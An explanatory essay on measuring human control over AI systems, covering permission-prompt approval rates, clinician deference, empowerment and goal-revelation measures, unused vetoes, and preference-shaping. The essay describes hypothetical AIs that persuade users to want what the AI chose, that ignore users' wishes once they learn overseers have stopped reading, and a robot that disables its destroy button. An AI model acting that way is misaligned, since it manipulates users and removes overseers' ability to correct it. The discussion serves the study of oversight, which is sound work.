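After an accident, an investigator usually has a single decision to judge and can't calculate an entropy from it. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) keep the original share for repeated decisions, estimating it from past records, and add two measures for single decisions.

The first asks whose information the decision needed. It compares three estimates of the situation: one from the system's information alone (S), one from the human's alone (H), and one that combines them correctly (C). The human's share is

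D(C,S) / [D(C,S) + D(C,H)],

where D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a symmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the combined estimate is close to the human's and far from the system's, her share is large.

In their worked example, a system flags an item as a signal, which taken alone makes the probability of a signal 72%. The human's own observation, taken alone, makes it 1%. Together they make it 8%. Her share is 79%, although the system is generally more sensitive than she is. She rejects the item, which was in fact a signal.

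The second measure rates how reasonable her action was given what she knew. It divides the exponential of her action's expected payoff by the exponential of the best available action's expected payoff. Rejecting the item had an expected payoff of 7.6 and accepting it −8.4, so her decision to reject it scores 1 despite the bad result. Accepting it would have scored almost 0.

Reasonableness ranks the careful and careless users correctly. Refusing a clearly dangerous command scores 1 and approving it scores close to 0, whatever the user's habits. But an investigator has to put numbers on the payoffs, and the score depends on their scale. Douer and Meyer describe a close case in which the worse option scores 78%. Stating the same payoffs in units a tenth the size would multiply every number by ten and lower the score to 9%.

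Neither measure shows how the human reached her decision. The first assumes that she combined the information correctly, so it gives the same share to someone who studied the evidence as to someone who never looked at it.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

The 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code is ambiguous in the same way as the two users' records. Even an ideal inspector in the factory experiment would go along with the good system on about 98% of items. The rate also leaves out many decisions that users have stopped making. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off the prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

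The study with 1,053 paid testers is more informative, because everyone received a command that should have been refused. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They refused 143 of the commands, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same set. Anthropic also has figures for how much the two overlapped.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
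|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked and only 5% of those it missed. If they had reviewed every command alongside the check and behaved the same way, they would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. By this count, the human's own share in catching danger was very small. Every command was dangerous, so no refusal could be a random error miscounted as a contribution.

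The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often the check or the testers would stop legitimate work. A check that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

Anthropic also examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because a model graded the harm and users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. People may use manual approval for riskier projects.

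### Clinicians before and after advice

Recording what people think before they see the AI's answer gives more direct evidence of deference. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the group sizes they list add up to 314. Three of the studies used a simulated AI with a preset accuracy of 70% or 80%.

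The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last column is the first minus the second, which leaves the cases where the clinician agreed with the AI both beforehand and afterwards.

| Study | Final answer agreed with the AI | Clinician switched to the AI's answer | Agreed before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 7% | 74% |
| Spinal X-rays | 72% | 19% | 53% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 79% | 10% | 69% |
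| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 3% | 68% |

Agreement was almost the same for the X-rays and the MRI scans, but clinicians switched to the AI's answer about six times as often with the X-rays. The final answers alone would not have shown this difference. The radiologists who read the MRI scans were too stubborn. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer roughly seven times as often as they switched.

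Averages can also hide deference within a group. In the heart study, novices who received advice without an explanation changed their answer in about a quarter of cases, always to the AI's. Most other groups changed fewer than one answer in ten.

These figures probably understate how much clinicians defer in ordinary work. Campagner and colleagues had participants commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it. In practice, the advice is often on the screen from the start. But some people change their answers simply because they look twice. In the MRI study, clinicians changed 6% of their answers, and only half of those changes moved to the AI's answer. A comparison group that looked twice without advice would show how many answers change without it.

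A programmer can't give a written verdict on every command before the assistant proposes it, so the useful data for permission prompts are the refusal rates for sound and faulty requests, recorded separately. The careful user refuses none of the sound requests and all of the faulty ones, while the careless user refuses 3% of each. Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of the dangerous commands that came after fifty or more prompts, and ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different people doing different work, but it puts the tired testers much closer to the careless user than to the careful one.

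## Whether outcomes follow the human's goals

None of the measures in bits described so far depends on what the human wants or whether anyone cares about the events it covers. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of a room whose owner cares whether it is clean, but not where each speck of dust lies. Recording whether the room is clean takes at most one bit, while recording the positions of the dust could take thousands. An AI that took over every decision about cleaning but let the owner rearrange the dust would barely reduce her empowerment.

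Philosophers and economists face the same difficulty when they try to measure freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* discusses whether all options should count equally or important ones should count for more. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, surveys the possible answers. Without knowing a person's preferences, a measure can do little more than count her options, an approach he considers profoundly arbitrary. If a measure uses one known set of preferences, only her best option matters, so losing all the others doesn't reduce her measured freedom. A compromise is to consider several sets of preferences that she might turn out to have. Individual power and goal revelation similarly use a list of goals that a person might pursue.

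### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham build individual power in two steps. The first is a capability C(s,g) for each goal g, which is roughly the probability that the human attains g from state s if she pursues it. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which a certain door is open. The capability is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if events have ended without it. Otherwise it is

C(s,g) = γ × the average of C(s′,g) over the possible next states s′,

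where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later success count for less. The average depends on the AI's policy and on a model of how the human acts when she wants g. The second step combines the capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ,

where the sum is over all goals on the list and the exponent ζ is greater than 1. Someone who can choose between k goals and attain any of them for certain, without delay, has log₂ k bits of individual power.

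Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. For example, adding an unattainable goal to the list must not change a person's power, and the powers from two independent situations must add up. Another axiom favours reliability by making a choice between two certain outcomes worth more than a choice between two coin tosses, which requires an exponent above 1. They suggest an exponent of 2, partly for symmetry. With that exponent, a person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits of power, and one who faces k equally likely outcomes whatever she does has −log₂ k bits.

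Individual power handles the keypad with ten thousand codes better than empowerment does. Suppose the two goals are an open door and a closed one, each person gets one try, and there is no discount for delay. The owner can attain either goal, so he has 1 bit of individual power. The visitor who doesn't know the code can reliably attain only the closed door, so her individual power is almost 0. If the owner is flustered and enters the code correctly only 60% of the time, his individual power falls to 0.44 bits, although his empowerment is still 1 bit.

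An AI could also raise a person's empowerment while making her less likely to get what she wants, by giving her a longer menu. Suppose each option fulfils a different goal, and she is nine times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one. With two options, she gets what she wants 90% of the time and has 0.70 bits of individual power. Her power peaks at 1.34 bits with eight options and falls to −0.53 bits with a hundred, because she then picks the right option only 8% of the time. Her empowerment keeps rising as the menu grows, reaching 6.64 bits at a hundred options.

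### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the human's goal as a random variable G, with N possible values that are equally likely unless stated otherwise. Goal revelation is the mutual information between this goal and the course of events ξ, meaning the sequence of states over a fixed number of steps:

I(G;ξ) = H(G) − H(G|ξ).

Goal revelation measures how much an observer learns about which goal the human was pursuing from watching events unfold. With N possible goals, the maximum is log₂ N bits. If the human acts the same way whatever she wants, goal revelation is zero. If she has a hundred possible goals but they lead to only two kinds of behaviour, it is at most 1 bit.

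Goal revelation doesn't depend on success. Someone who waits outside a closed shop reveals what she wants without getting it.

### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that these quantities form a chain:

B ≤ I(G;ξ) ≤ I(actions → ξ) ≤ empowerment.

B is a lower bound calculated from individual power, and I(actions → ξ) is the directed information from the human's actions to the course of events. Empowerment here means closed-loop empowerment.

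The proof assumes that the human keeps one goal throughout and that everyone can see the full state. It also assumes that the AI has no access to the goal, so its actions depend only on the state. The floor also requires that all goals are equally likely, that no course of events satisfies two of them, and that none is already met at the start. If the human could attain several goals in turn, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only the first.

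The last inequality holds because empowerment is defined as the largest directed information that any way of choosing actions could produce. The human's actual behaviour, averaged over her possible goals, is one such way.

For the middle inequality, consider how much the goal and the actions together tell an observer about each new state, given the earlier states. The chain rule splits this total in two ways. Taking the actions first gives I(actions → ξ) and nothing more, because the goal can affect events only through the human's actions. Taking the goal first gives I(G;ξ) plus whatever the actions add once the goal is known. The two totals must be equal, so

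I(actions → ξ) = I(G;ξ) + I(actions → ξ | G).

The last term can't be negative, which proves the inequality. It represents influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as mistakes and random exploration.

The proof uses directed information because ordinary mutual information would also count the human's reactions to events, as it did for the listener who wrote down the radio station's coin tosses.

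To derive the floor, imagine an observer who guesses the human's goal by checking which goal the events satisfied. Whenever the human succeeds, the guess is correct. The probability of a correct guess is therefore at least the average capability, and raising capabilities to the power ζ can only lower them:

P(correct) ≥ (1/N) Σ C(s,g) ≥ (1/N) Σ C(s,g)^ζ = 2^I / N,

where I is individual power. The observer's error rate is then at most e = 1 − 2^I / N. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts an error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty about the goal. Subtracting this limit from the initial uncertainty gives

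B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If e is no better than random guessing, the floor is 0.

The guaranteed minimum of goal revelation rises with individual power and reaches log₂ N when the human can attain every goal with certainty. An AI that increases individual power therefore raises this minimum, but it doesn't necessarily raise goal revelation itself, which may already have been well above the minimum.

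### The approval example with goals

Suppose that in each round of the approval example the human wants outcome 0 or outcome 1, with equal probability. The AI doesn't know which she wants and still recommends an option by coin toss, so its recommendation matches her goal in half the rounds. She departs from the recommendation in only 3% of rounds, so she can attain her goal in at most 53%. If the AI knew her goal, she could approve at the same rate and attain her goal in nearly every round.

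She could reach 53% by following the recommendation without thinking in 94% of rounds and choosing what she wants in the other 6%. Half of those 6% happen to match the recommendation, so her choice matches it in the usual 97% of rounds. The table shows the chain for a single round, with an exponent of 1 and no discount for delay, both of which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow.

| Quantity | Human who follows 97% of recommendations | Human who always chooses what she wants |
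|---|---|---|
| Floor from individual power | 0.003 bits | 1 bit |
| Goal revelation | 0.031 bits | 1 bit |
| Directed information from her choices to events | 0.194 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Of the four measures, only empowerment is the same for both people. The human who usually follows the AI leaves 0.806 bits of the channel's capacity unused. Most of her 0.194 bits of directed information comes from random variation in whether she stops to think, which is unrelated to her goal.

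### Influence without attainment

In this example, all four quantities are high when the human gets what she wants. But a high value doesn't always mean that she does, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show by constructing cases in which a quantity higher in the chain is large and the human attains nothing.

| Interface | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Floor | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
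| Switches respond, rooms blocked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Rooms open, switches frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Working interface with two goals | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.531 bits | 90% |
| The same interface, scrambled | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |

In the first two rows, a person wants to enter one of four rooms within three steps. A board of seven switches has no bearing on her goals. One AI lets her work the switches but blocks every door. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible courses of events and 9 bits of empowerment. The other AI freezes the switches and opens the doors. She can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which gives 13 courses of events and 3.70 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher with the AI that blocks everything she wants, and adding switches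 or steps can make the difference arbitrarily large.

The ranking stays the same if only the final state counts. After three steps, the board can be in any of 64 settings, which gives 6 bits, compared with 2.32 bits for her five possible locations (the four rooms or outside them). If the outcome includes only her location, her empowerment with the blocking AI is correctly zero. But an analyst who leaves out the switches has already decided that they don't matter to her, which is much of what choosing a list of goals involves.

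Directed information avoids this error as long as she pursues her goals. She keeps trying the doors, but nothing happens, so her actions generate no directed information. Her potential influence is large, but it doesn't help her achieve her goals.

The last two rows describe an interface for two goals. Normally, it delivers the goal the human pursues 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing about that goal, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Someone then swaps the connections so that pursuing either goal delivers the other one. An observer who knows about the swap can infer the human's goal from what happens as well as before, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits even though the human never attains her goal.

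Other measures in bits have the same weakness because they don't depend on which result belongs to which goal. If the AI in the approval example did the opposite of every choice the human made, her empowerment, her information flow to the outcome and the strength of the arrow from her choice would all still be 1 bit. The average causal effect has a sign, so it would reveal the reversal by changing from 1 to −1.

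Reddy, Levine and Dragan had already pointed out in *First Contact* (2022) that randomly rearranging the keys on a keyboard preserves the information flowing from typist to screen. They proposed adding a second quantity, the mutual information between the current state and the user's command, because they assumed that a confusing interface makes people's commands more erratic. They tested the combined score on 540,000 examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing video games. Its average rank correlation with task success was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and in every domain the highest-scoring interface was also the best for the task.

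The zero in the table assumes that the person doesn't adapt. If she noticed that her two goals were swapped, she could ask for the opposite of what she wanted and again succeed 90% of the time, just as a typist can learn a scrambled keyboard layout. The assumption is plausible when she decides only once or doesn't see the results until much later. In those cases her commands wouldn't become erratic either, so the score from Reddy and colleagues could miss the problem too.

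### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 simulated situations, divided into 1,000 groups of 50. In each situation, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and every outcome was a goal. The probabilities linking actions to outcomes were random, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the outcome she wanted.

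The chain held in every state, as the proof requires. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Directed information equalled goal revelation throughout, because a person who always acts the same way for a given goal adds no random variation of their own.

Fully identifying one goal out of five would take 2.32 bits, so observers would have learned only about a fifth of the information needed. Most of the shortfall, 1.687 bits, arose because different actions could lead to the same outcome. Another 0.138 bits arose because two goals required the same action in about a third of the states.

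The measures often disagreed about which of the 50 states in a group was best for the person. The same state ranked highest on empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of groups, and on goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this agreement with a coin flip. The disagreements were mostly small. On average, the state with the highest floor had more goal revelation than about 96% of the states in its group.

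The simulation favoured agreement between empowerment and goal revelation because every outcome was a goal, with no irrelevant switches, and nobody had scrambled the results. The agreement weakened as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew. The simulation suggests that empowerment is a fair guide to goal revelation when everything a person can affect matters to her, which is rarely true of real software.

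### A floor from interaction logs

The floor B depends on what would happen if the human pursued each goal on the list, including those she never pursues. Logs don't contain this information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second floor from two averages that an analyst can estimate from records of use. P is the share of interactions that satisfy the goal the user was pursuing. K is the average number of goals on the list that an interaction satisfies, whether or not the user wanted them. With N equally likely goals, K/N is how often an interaction would satisfy a goal picked at random. Goal revelation is then at least

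d = P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)].

This lower bound is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probability of success when the user pursues a goal and the probability of success by chance. It records only whether each interaction succeeded, and discarding the other information can lower the estimate but not raise it. Unlike B, the bound allows one course of events to satisfy several goals.

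Suppose a customer-service assistant has users with ten possible goals, and the average conversation satisfies two of them, so chance success is 20%. If users attain their own goal in 80% of conversations, the floor is 1.2 bits. It drops to 0.32 bits if they succeed half the time and to 0 if they succeed 20% of the time. But if they never succeed, it rises to 0.32 bits again, because an assistant's behavior also carries information about users' goals when it reliably avoids them. Anyone who monitors a system this way has to check whether the success rate is above or below chance, as well as the size of the floor.

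Calculating P requires knowing which goals each interaction satisfied and which goal the user was pursuing. Software can often determine which goals were satisfied if an analyst can describe them as patterns in the log. In a programming assistant, the opening request is a natural source for the user's goal, but it leaves out much of what she wants, such as keeping her other files intact. Inferring the goal from what she finally accepted would be worse, since almost every interaction would then look like a success. Asking users what they want before the AI makes a suggestion would avoid this problem, much as the studies of clinicians recorded a diagnosis before showing the AI's advice.

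Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using this floor to track how much goal revelation users retain after a system is released. They advise against training an AI to raise it, because using a measurement as a reward corrupts the measurement.

### Choosing the goals and modelling the human

Individual power and goal revelation exclude irrelevant influence only because someone has listed the relevant goals. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a poor or manipulated list can distort the result. For instance, a goal listed in many slightly different versions counts many times. They hope to derive lists from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, which wouldn't require data about any particular person.

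They also describe avoiding the choice by treating every possible state of the world as a goal. In the example with the switches, this would bring back the original problem. The person facing blocked doors could reach 64 states, differing only in the switches, and would have 6 bits of individual power, while the person with open doors could reach five states and would have 2.32 bits. Foster describes the same effect in measures of freedom. As the range of preferences a person might have widens from one to all possible preferences, a measure based on preferences can become a plain count of options.

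Shortening the list requires deciding whose judgement to use. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) discusses proposals to measure freedom by the preferences a person could reasonably hold. People disagree about what is reasonable, and deriving reasonable preferences from someone's deeper values requires knowledge that outsiders rarely have. Costella defends using the person's actual preferences instead, but an AI designer may not know these preferences either.

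The model of the human matters just as much. If a designer assumes the human in the approval example always chooses what she wants, her individual power is 1 bit, the same as her empowerment. If the designer instead models her actual behaviour, with an exponent of 1, her power is 0.08 bits. We can't tell from the approval log which model is right, because it doesn't record her goals. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" by an AI whose world model, list of goals or model of human behaviour is convenient but inaccurate. An AI that scored itself on human power could look successful just by assuming that people were paying attention.

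A small experiment shows why an AI designer might still want to use such a score. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a simulated robot shared a grid with a human behind a locked door. The robot's only aim was to increase the human's power to reach any open cell. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without guessing where the human wanted to go.

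Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say they don't claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself. Of these, only individual power guarantees anything about whether people attain their goals, and an AI that maximises it could still manipulate the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham are more hopeful about their own objective, which combines individual power across people and over time, but they call for independent attempts to find its flaws. In one of their models, a robot that makes a person more powerful can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Under most conditions the robot disables only the destroy button, because the person would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed.

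## Unused vetoes, anticipated wishes and shaped preferences

Goal revelation can't exceed the directed information from the human's actions, but the proof assumes that the AI has no access to the human's goal. Many assistants have a good idea of what their users want, either because they have learned to predict it or because they have persuaded their users to want it. A user can then get what she wants every time without doing anything that changes the outcome.

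Three hypothetical systems work in rounds. In each round, the human wants option 0 or option 1 with equal probability. The AI proposes an option, she approves it, and the system carries it out. She could veto the proposal, and the system would then carry out the other option, but she never does.

- The anticipating AI knows what she already wants and proposes it, because she reads every proposal and would veto anything else. Nothing the AI says changes her wishes.
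- The indifferent AI proposes an option by coin toss, whatever she wants. She approves out of habit, without reading.
- The persuading AI picks an option by coin toss and talks her into wanting it. Then it proposes whatever she now wants, because she too reads every proposal and would veto anything else.

The logs record proposals, approvals and outcomes, but not wishes or conversations. In all three logs, the proposals look like fair coin tosses, the human approves every one, and the outcome matches the proposal. Nobody could work out which system produced which log, however long the logs were.

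In all three systems, the human always approves, so her approvals carry 0 bits of information to the outcomes and the arrow from them has zero strength, as with an AI's constant recommendation. Her empowerment is still 1 bit in each system, because she could bring about either option once a proposal appears.

The systems differ in goal revelation, which here is the mutual information between the human's goal and the outcome. The outcome has 1 bit of entropy in each system. With the anticipating or persuading AI, knowing her goal is enough to predict the outcome, so goal revelation is 1 bit. It is 0 bits with the indifferent AI, because her goal doesn't help predict the outcome.

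In two of the systems, goal revelation is 1 bit although her actions generate no directed information. With the anticipating AI, her goal affects the outcome through the AI's proposals instead of through her own actions. The persuading AI breaks another assumption made by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, that the probabilities of the goals are set before the interaction starts and don't depend on what the AI does, because here the AI's coin toss decides what she wants.

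### Setting the goal and varying the persuasion

Suppose an experimenter sets the human's goal at random, for instance by paying her for one of the two options, after any persuasion has ended but before the AI makes its proposal. The anticipating AI and the persuading AI both propose the option she now wants, so the outcome follows the goal she was given. The indifferent AI still tosses a coin, so she gets what she wants half the time. This experiment identifies the indifferent AI but gives the same result for the other two.

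To distinguish a system that persuades the human from one that anticipates the human's wishes, the experimenter has to choose at random which option the AI argues for. The human's goal will shift with the AI's argument only in the persuading system.

| Quantity | Anticipating AI | Indifferent AI | Persuading AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information from her approvals to the outcome | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
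| Information between her goal and the outcome | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The same, when an experimenter sets her goal | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Information from the AI's arguments to her goal, when an experimenter sets the arguments | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An experiment that only switches the AI's persuasion off may miss its effect on what a person wants. If she wants each option half the time with or without the AI, comparing the two averages shows no effect, even if the AI changed her wishes in individual cases. To detect the effect, the experimenter needs to vary which option the AI argues for, or know what each person wanted beforehand.

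Recording earlier wishes helps but isn't enough. With the persuading AI, what she wanted before the conversation shares 0 bits with the outcome. It would also share 0 bits if she had changed her mind after reading the news and an anticipating AI had acted on her new wishes. We can tell whether the AI changed her mind only by varying what it says.

Real persuasion also sometimes fails. Suppose the AI persuades her in half the rounds where she starts out disagreeing, and in the other half gives way and proposes what she wants. The outcome then matches her original wish in 75% of rounds, and matches the AI's original choice equally often. Her original wish and the AI's original choice each share 0.189 bits with the outcome. Her final wish still shares the full bit, because she and the AI always agree by the time she approves.

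### The case for counting an unused veto

The human with the anticipating AI only ever approves, yet she gets exactly what she wants because she could refuse. Political scientists have long known about this kind of influence. Carl Friedrich called it the rule of anticipated reactions and gave a chapter to influence and this rule in *Man and His Government* (1963).

His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. Someone asked Crowe in private how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, and he could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Crowe was in effect counting vetoes, and Friedrich thought that he had overlooked most of the influence. Almost every day, officials discussed how the public or Parliament would react to some move, and by guessing correctly they avoided having to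 reverse it.

Friedrich thought this influence could be harmful. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Lord Grey, hesitated to make Britain's position clear because he feared how the Liberal public would react. Friedrich regarded this as influence "of the most fatal sort".

He also expected anyone who had forced at least one reversal to have influence well beyond that case. This seems sensible for AI systems too, since an AI that has met a veto has a reason to expect another. A log without any vetoes gives an analyst much less evidence of such influence.

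The philosopher Philip Pettit allows for such influence in *Democracy* (2024), where he writes that citizens can control their government on "an active or standby basis". They exercise active control when they protest in the courts, the media or the streets, and standby control when they are ready to protest against things the government might do. Pettit also distinguishes hands-on control from control at arm's length, where independent bodies such as inspectorates act for the citizens. By analogy, someone who relies on an automatic check to block dangerous commands could still have standby control, provided she has authority over the check.

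Pettit applies the same idea to a single person. Someone driving home from work may follow the usual route out of habit, without deliberating, but deliberation can keep what he calls "standby or virtual control" over the driving. On this view, an experienced user who approves routine requests out of habit hasn't necessarily lost control, because they may still stop at an unusual one.

A veto that deters the AI never has to be used, so counting refusals would give the least control to the person whose wishes the AI respects most. But deterrence depends on what the AI expects. Suppose that an AI weighs gains against losses, and that it gains 1 if an unwanted proposal gets through and loses c if the human vetoes it. If she vetoes unwanted proposals with probability p, the threat deters the AI only when

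c > (1 − p)/p.

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the threat of a veto would deter an AI only if it would lose more than six times as much from a veto as it would gain from approval. At the 5% refusal rate found late in a session, the loss would have to be 19 times the gain. An AI that overestimates its overseer's vigilance will behave well even if she has stopped reading its proposals. If it discovers that she isn't reading them, it can start ignoring her wishes, and the log of proposals and approvals needn't change.

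### A power that plays no part

A veto can also go unused because the AI would have done the same thing without it. A thought experiment in Frankfurt's (1969) *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* helps to separate this case from deterrence. It concerns people who could not have acted otherwise, although the circumstances that ruled out alternatives did not cause them to act as they did.

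In Frankfurt's best-known case, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and will intervene only if Jones is going to decide on something else. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though Jones had no alternative.

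Black has a great deal of potential influence over Jones but exercises none of it, and a human with an unused veto can be in the same position. A faithful AI, trained to do what the user wants whether or not she has a veto, would produce the same log as the anticipating AI, and her goal would again share 1 bit with the outcome. An experimenter could distinguish the two by disabling the veto and telling the AI. The faithful AI would go on serving her, while the anticipating AI would no longer have any reason to. Her veto therefore helps explain the outcomes only with the anticipating AI, though it is still worth having as a safeguard with the faithful one.

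An AI can also play Black's role. Suppose an AI wants option 1 in every round and overrides the human only when she picks option 0. If she happens to want option 1 throughout, she appears in the log to choose freely, and the AI does nothing. Measuring her empowerment, which is 0 bits, exposes this arrangement, as would setting her goal to option 0. Political philosophers make a similar point about a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes, but who can do so only with the master's permission.

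Anyone who counts a human's unused veto as control should also count an AI's unused override, because both are potential influence.

Frankfurt's argument is about responsibility, and its conclusion doesn't apply to control. *Responsibility and Control* (1982), a reply to Frankfurt, accepts that responsibility need not require control. Someone who approves an AI's proposals may therefore be responsible for them without having controlled them.

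### When the human could not notice a reason to refuse

Standby control needs a trigger. The driver on the usual route has it only if a closed road would catch her attention. If she has fallen asleep, her hands are still near the wheel, but her deliberation no longer controls anything.

In his account of democracy, Pettit lists freedom of information, expression and association as a precondition of contesting what a government does. Citizens who can't find out what their government is doing may have the right to protest but still lack standby control. An overseer who sees only a summary written by the AI is in a similar position.

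The loss can be large even if the veto works every time the human uses it. Suppose the human with the indifferent AI starts reading some of the proposals, and notices and vetoes an unwanted one with probability d. Half the proposals are unwanted, so she gets what she wants with probability (1 + d)/2.

| Chance of noticing an unwanted proposal | She gets what she wants | Information between her goal and the outcome |
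|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 95% | 0.714 bits |
| 50% | 75% | 0.189 bits |
| 13.6% | 56.8% | 0.013 bits |
| 0% | 50% | 0 bits |

Her empowerment is 1 bit in every row. With the testers' refusal rate, almost nothing of her goal reaches the outcome.

An unused veto should count as control when the user would notice an unwanted proposal and refuse it. If she couldn't notice, the veto is only nominal. The veto explains the AI's good behaviour when the AI's proposals depend on the prospect of refusal. An AI that persuades its user is harder to judge, because she notices everything and has no wish to refuse.

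### Power over what people want

The political theorist Steven Lukes (2012) describes a view of power in which the powerful may avert conflict by shaping how others see and understand things, so that those others want what the powerful want them to want. In a passage quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013), he suggests that this may be "the supreme exercise of power".

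Lukes objected to theorists who looked for power in open disagreements. *Lukes on power* (The Scribbler's Pen, 2010) quotes him as saying that they noticed that power, as they understood it, shows up only in actual conflict, and wrongly inferred that power requires conflict. An approval log has the same limitation, because it records conflict only as vetoes and a person who has been successfully persuaded doesn't veto.

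In his view, such power can be unintentional and hidden even from those who have it, so an AI could have it without any plan to manipulate anyone. He also holds that the people subject to it usually take an active part, so a user who asks for advice and welcomes it may still be under its influence.

It is hard to say which changes of mind are objectionable. A doctor who persuades a patient to want to give up smoking has shaped the patient's wishes, and so has an advertiser who made the patient want to start. The information from argument to goal could be 1 bit in both cases. Lukes holds that one party exercises power over another when it affects the other contrary to the other's interests. This separates the doctor from the advertiser, but it requires deciding what a person's interests are when they differ from what she says she wants. An experiment on the AI's arguments can show that the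 AI changed her mind, but judging whether it wronged her requires a standard that the experiment can't supply.

### Disempowerment potential in Claude.ai conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for risks of this kind in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They use the user's own values as the standard, and call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

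They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or she might be short of time and ask it to draft a public comment, which then misstates her position. Under their definition, she would be disempowered even though she could have written the comment herself. Deference alone doesn't count as disempowerment, since people can defer to someone who serves their values well.

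A transcript rarely reveals what a user's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation could have one of these effects. They also looked for signs that a conversation had actually had such an effect, but only within the conversation itself. The figures for potential therefore don't show what people went on to believe or do. The study covers three kinds of potential:

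- Reality distortion potential is the risk that the AI distorts the user's beliefs. A severe case would be an AI confirming a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when the user hands moral judgements to the AI. In a severe case, she does so systematically and trusts only its ethical guidance.
- Action distortion potential arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values. In a severe case, she does this across many parts of her life.

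A small language model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. The filter kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations in a validation test, and more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases.

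Of the three severe kinds, reality distortion potential was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. If the model wrongly rated even one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for most of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise estimates. They also point out that at a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

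The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for healthcare and wellness and under 1% for software development. Studies of permission prompts in programming tools may therefore provide little evidence about the areas where people are most likely to hand over personal judgements.

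In conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential, the AI most often wrote complete scripts, such as messages to a partner, which users appeared to send unchanged. These transcripts are ambiguous in the same way as the logs of the three systems. The AI may have written what the user already wanted to say, something she accepted without thinking, or something it had persuaded her to want to say.

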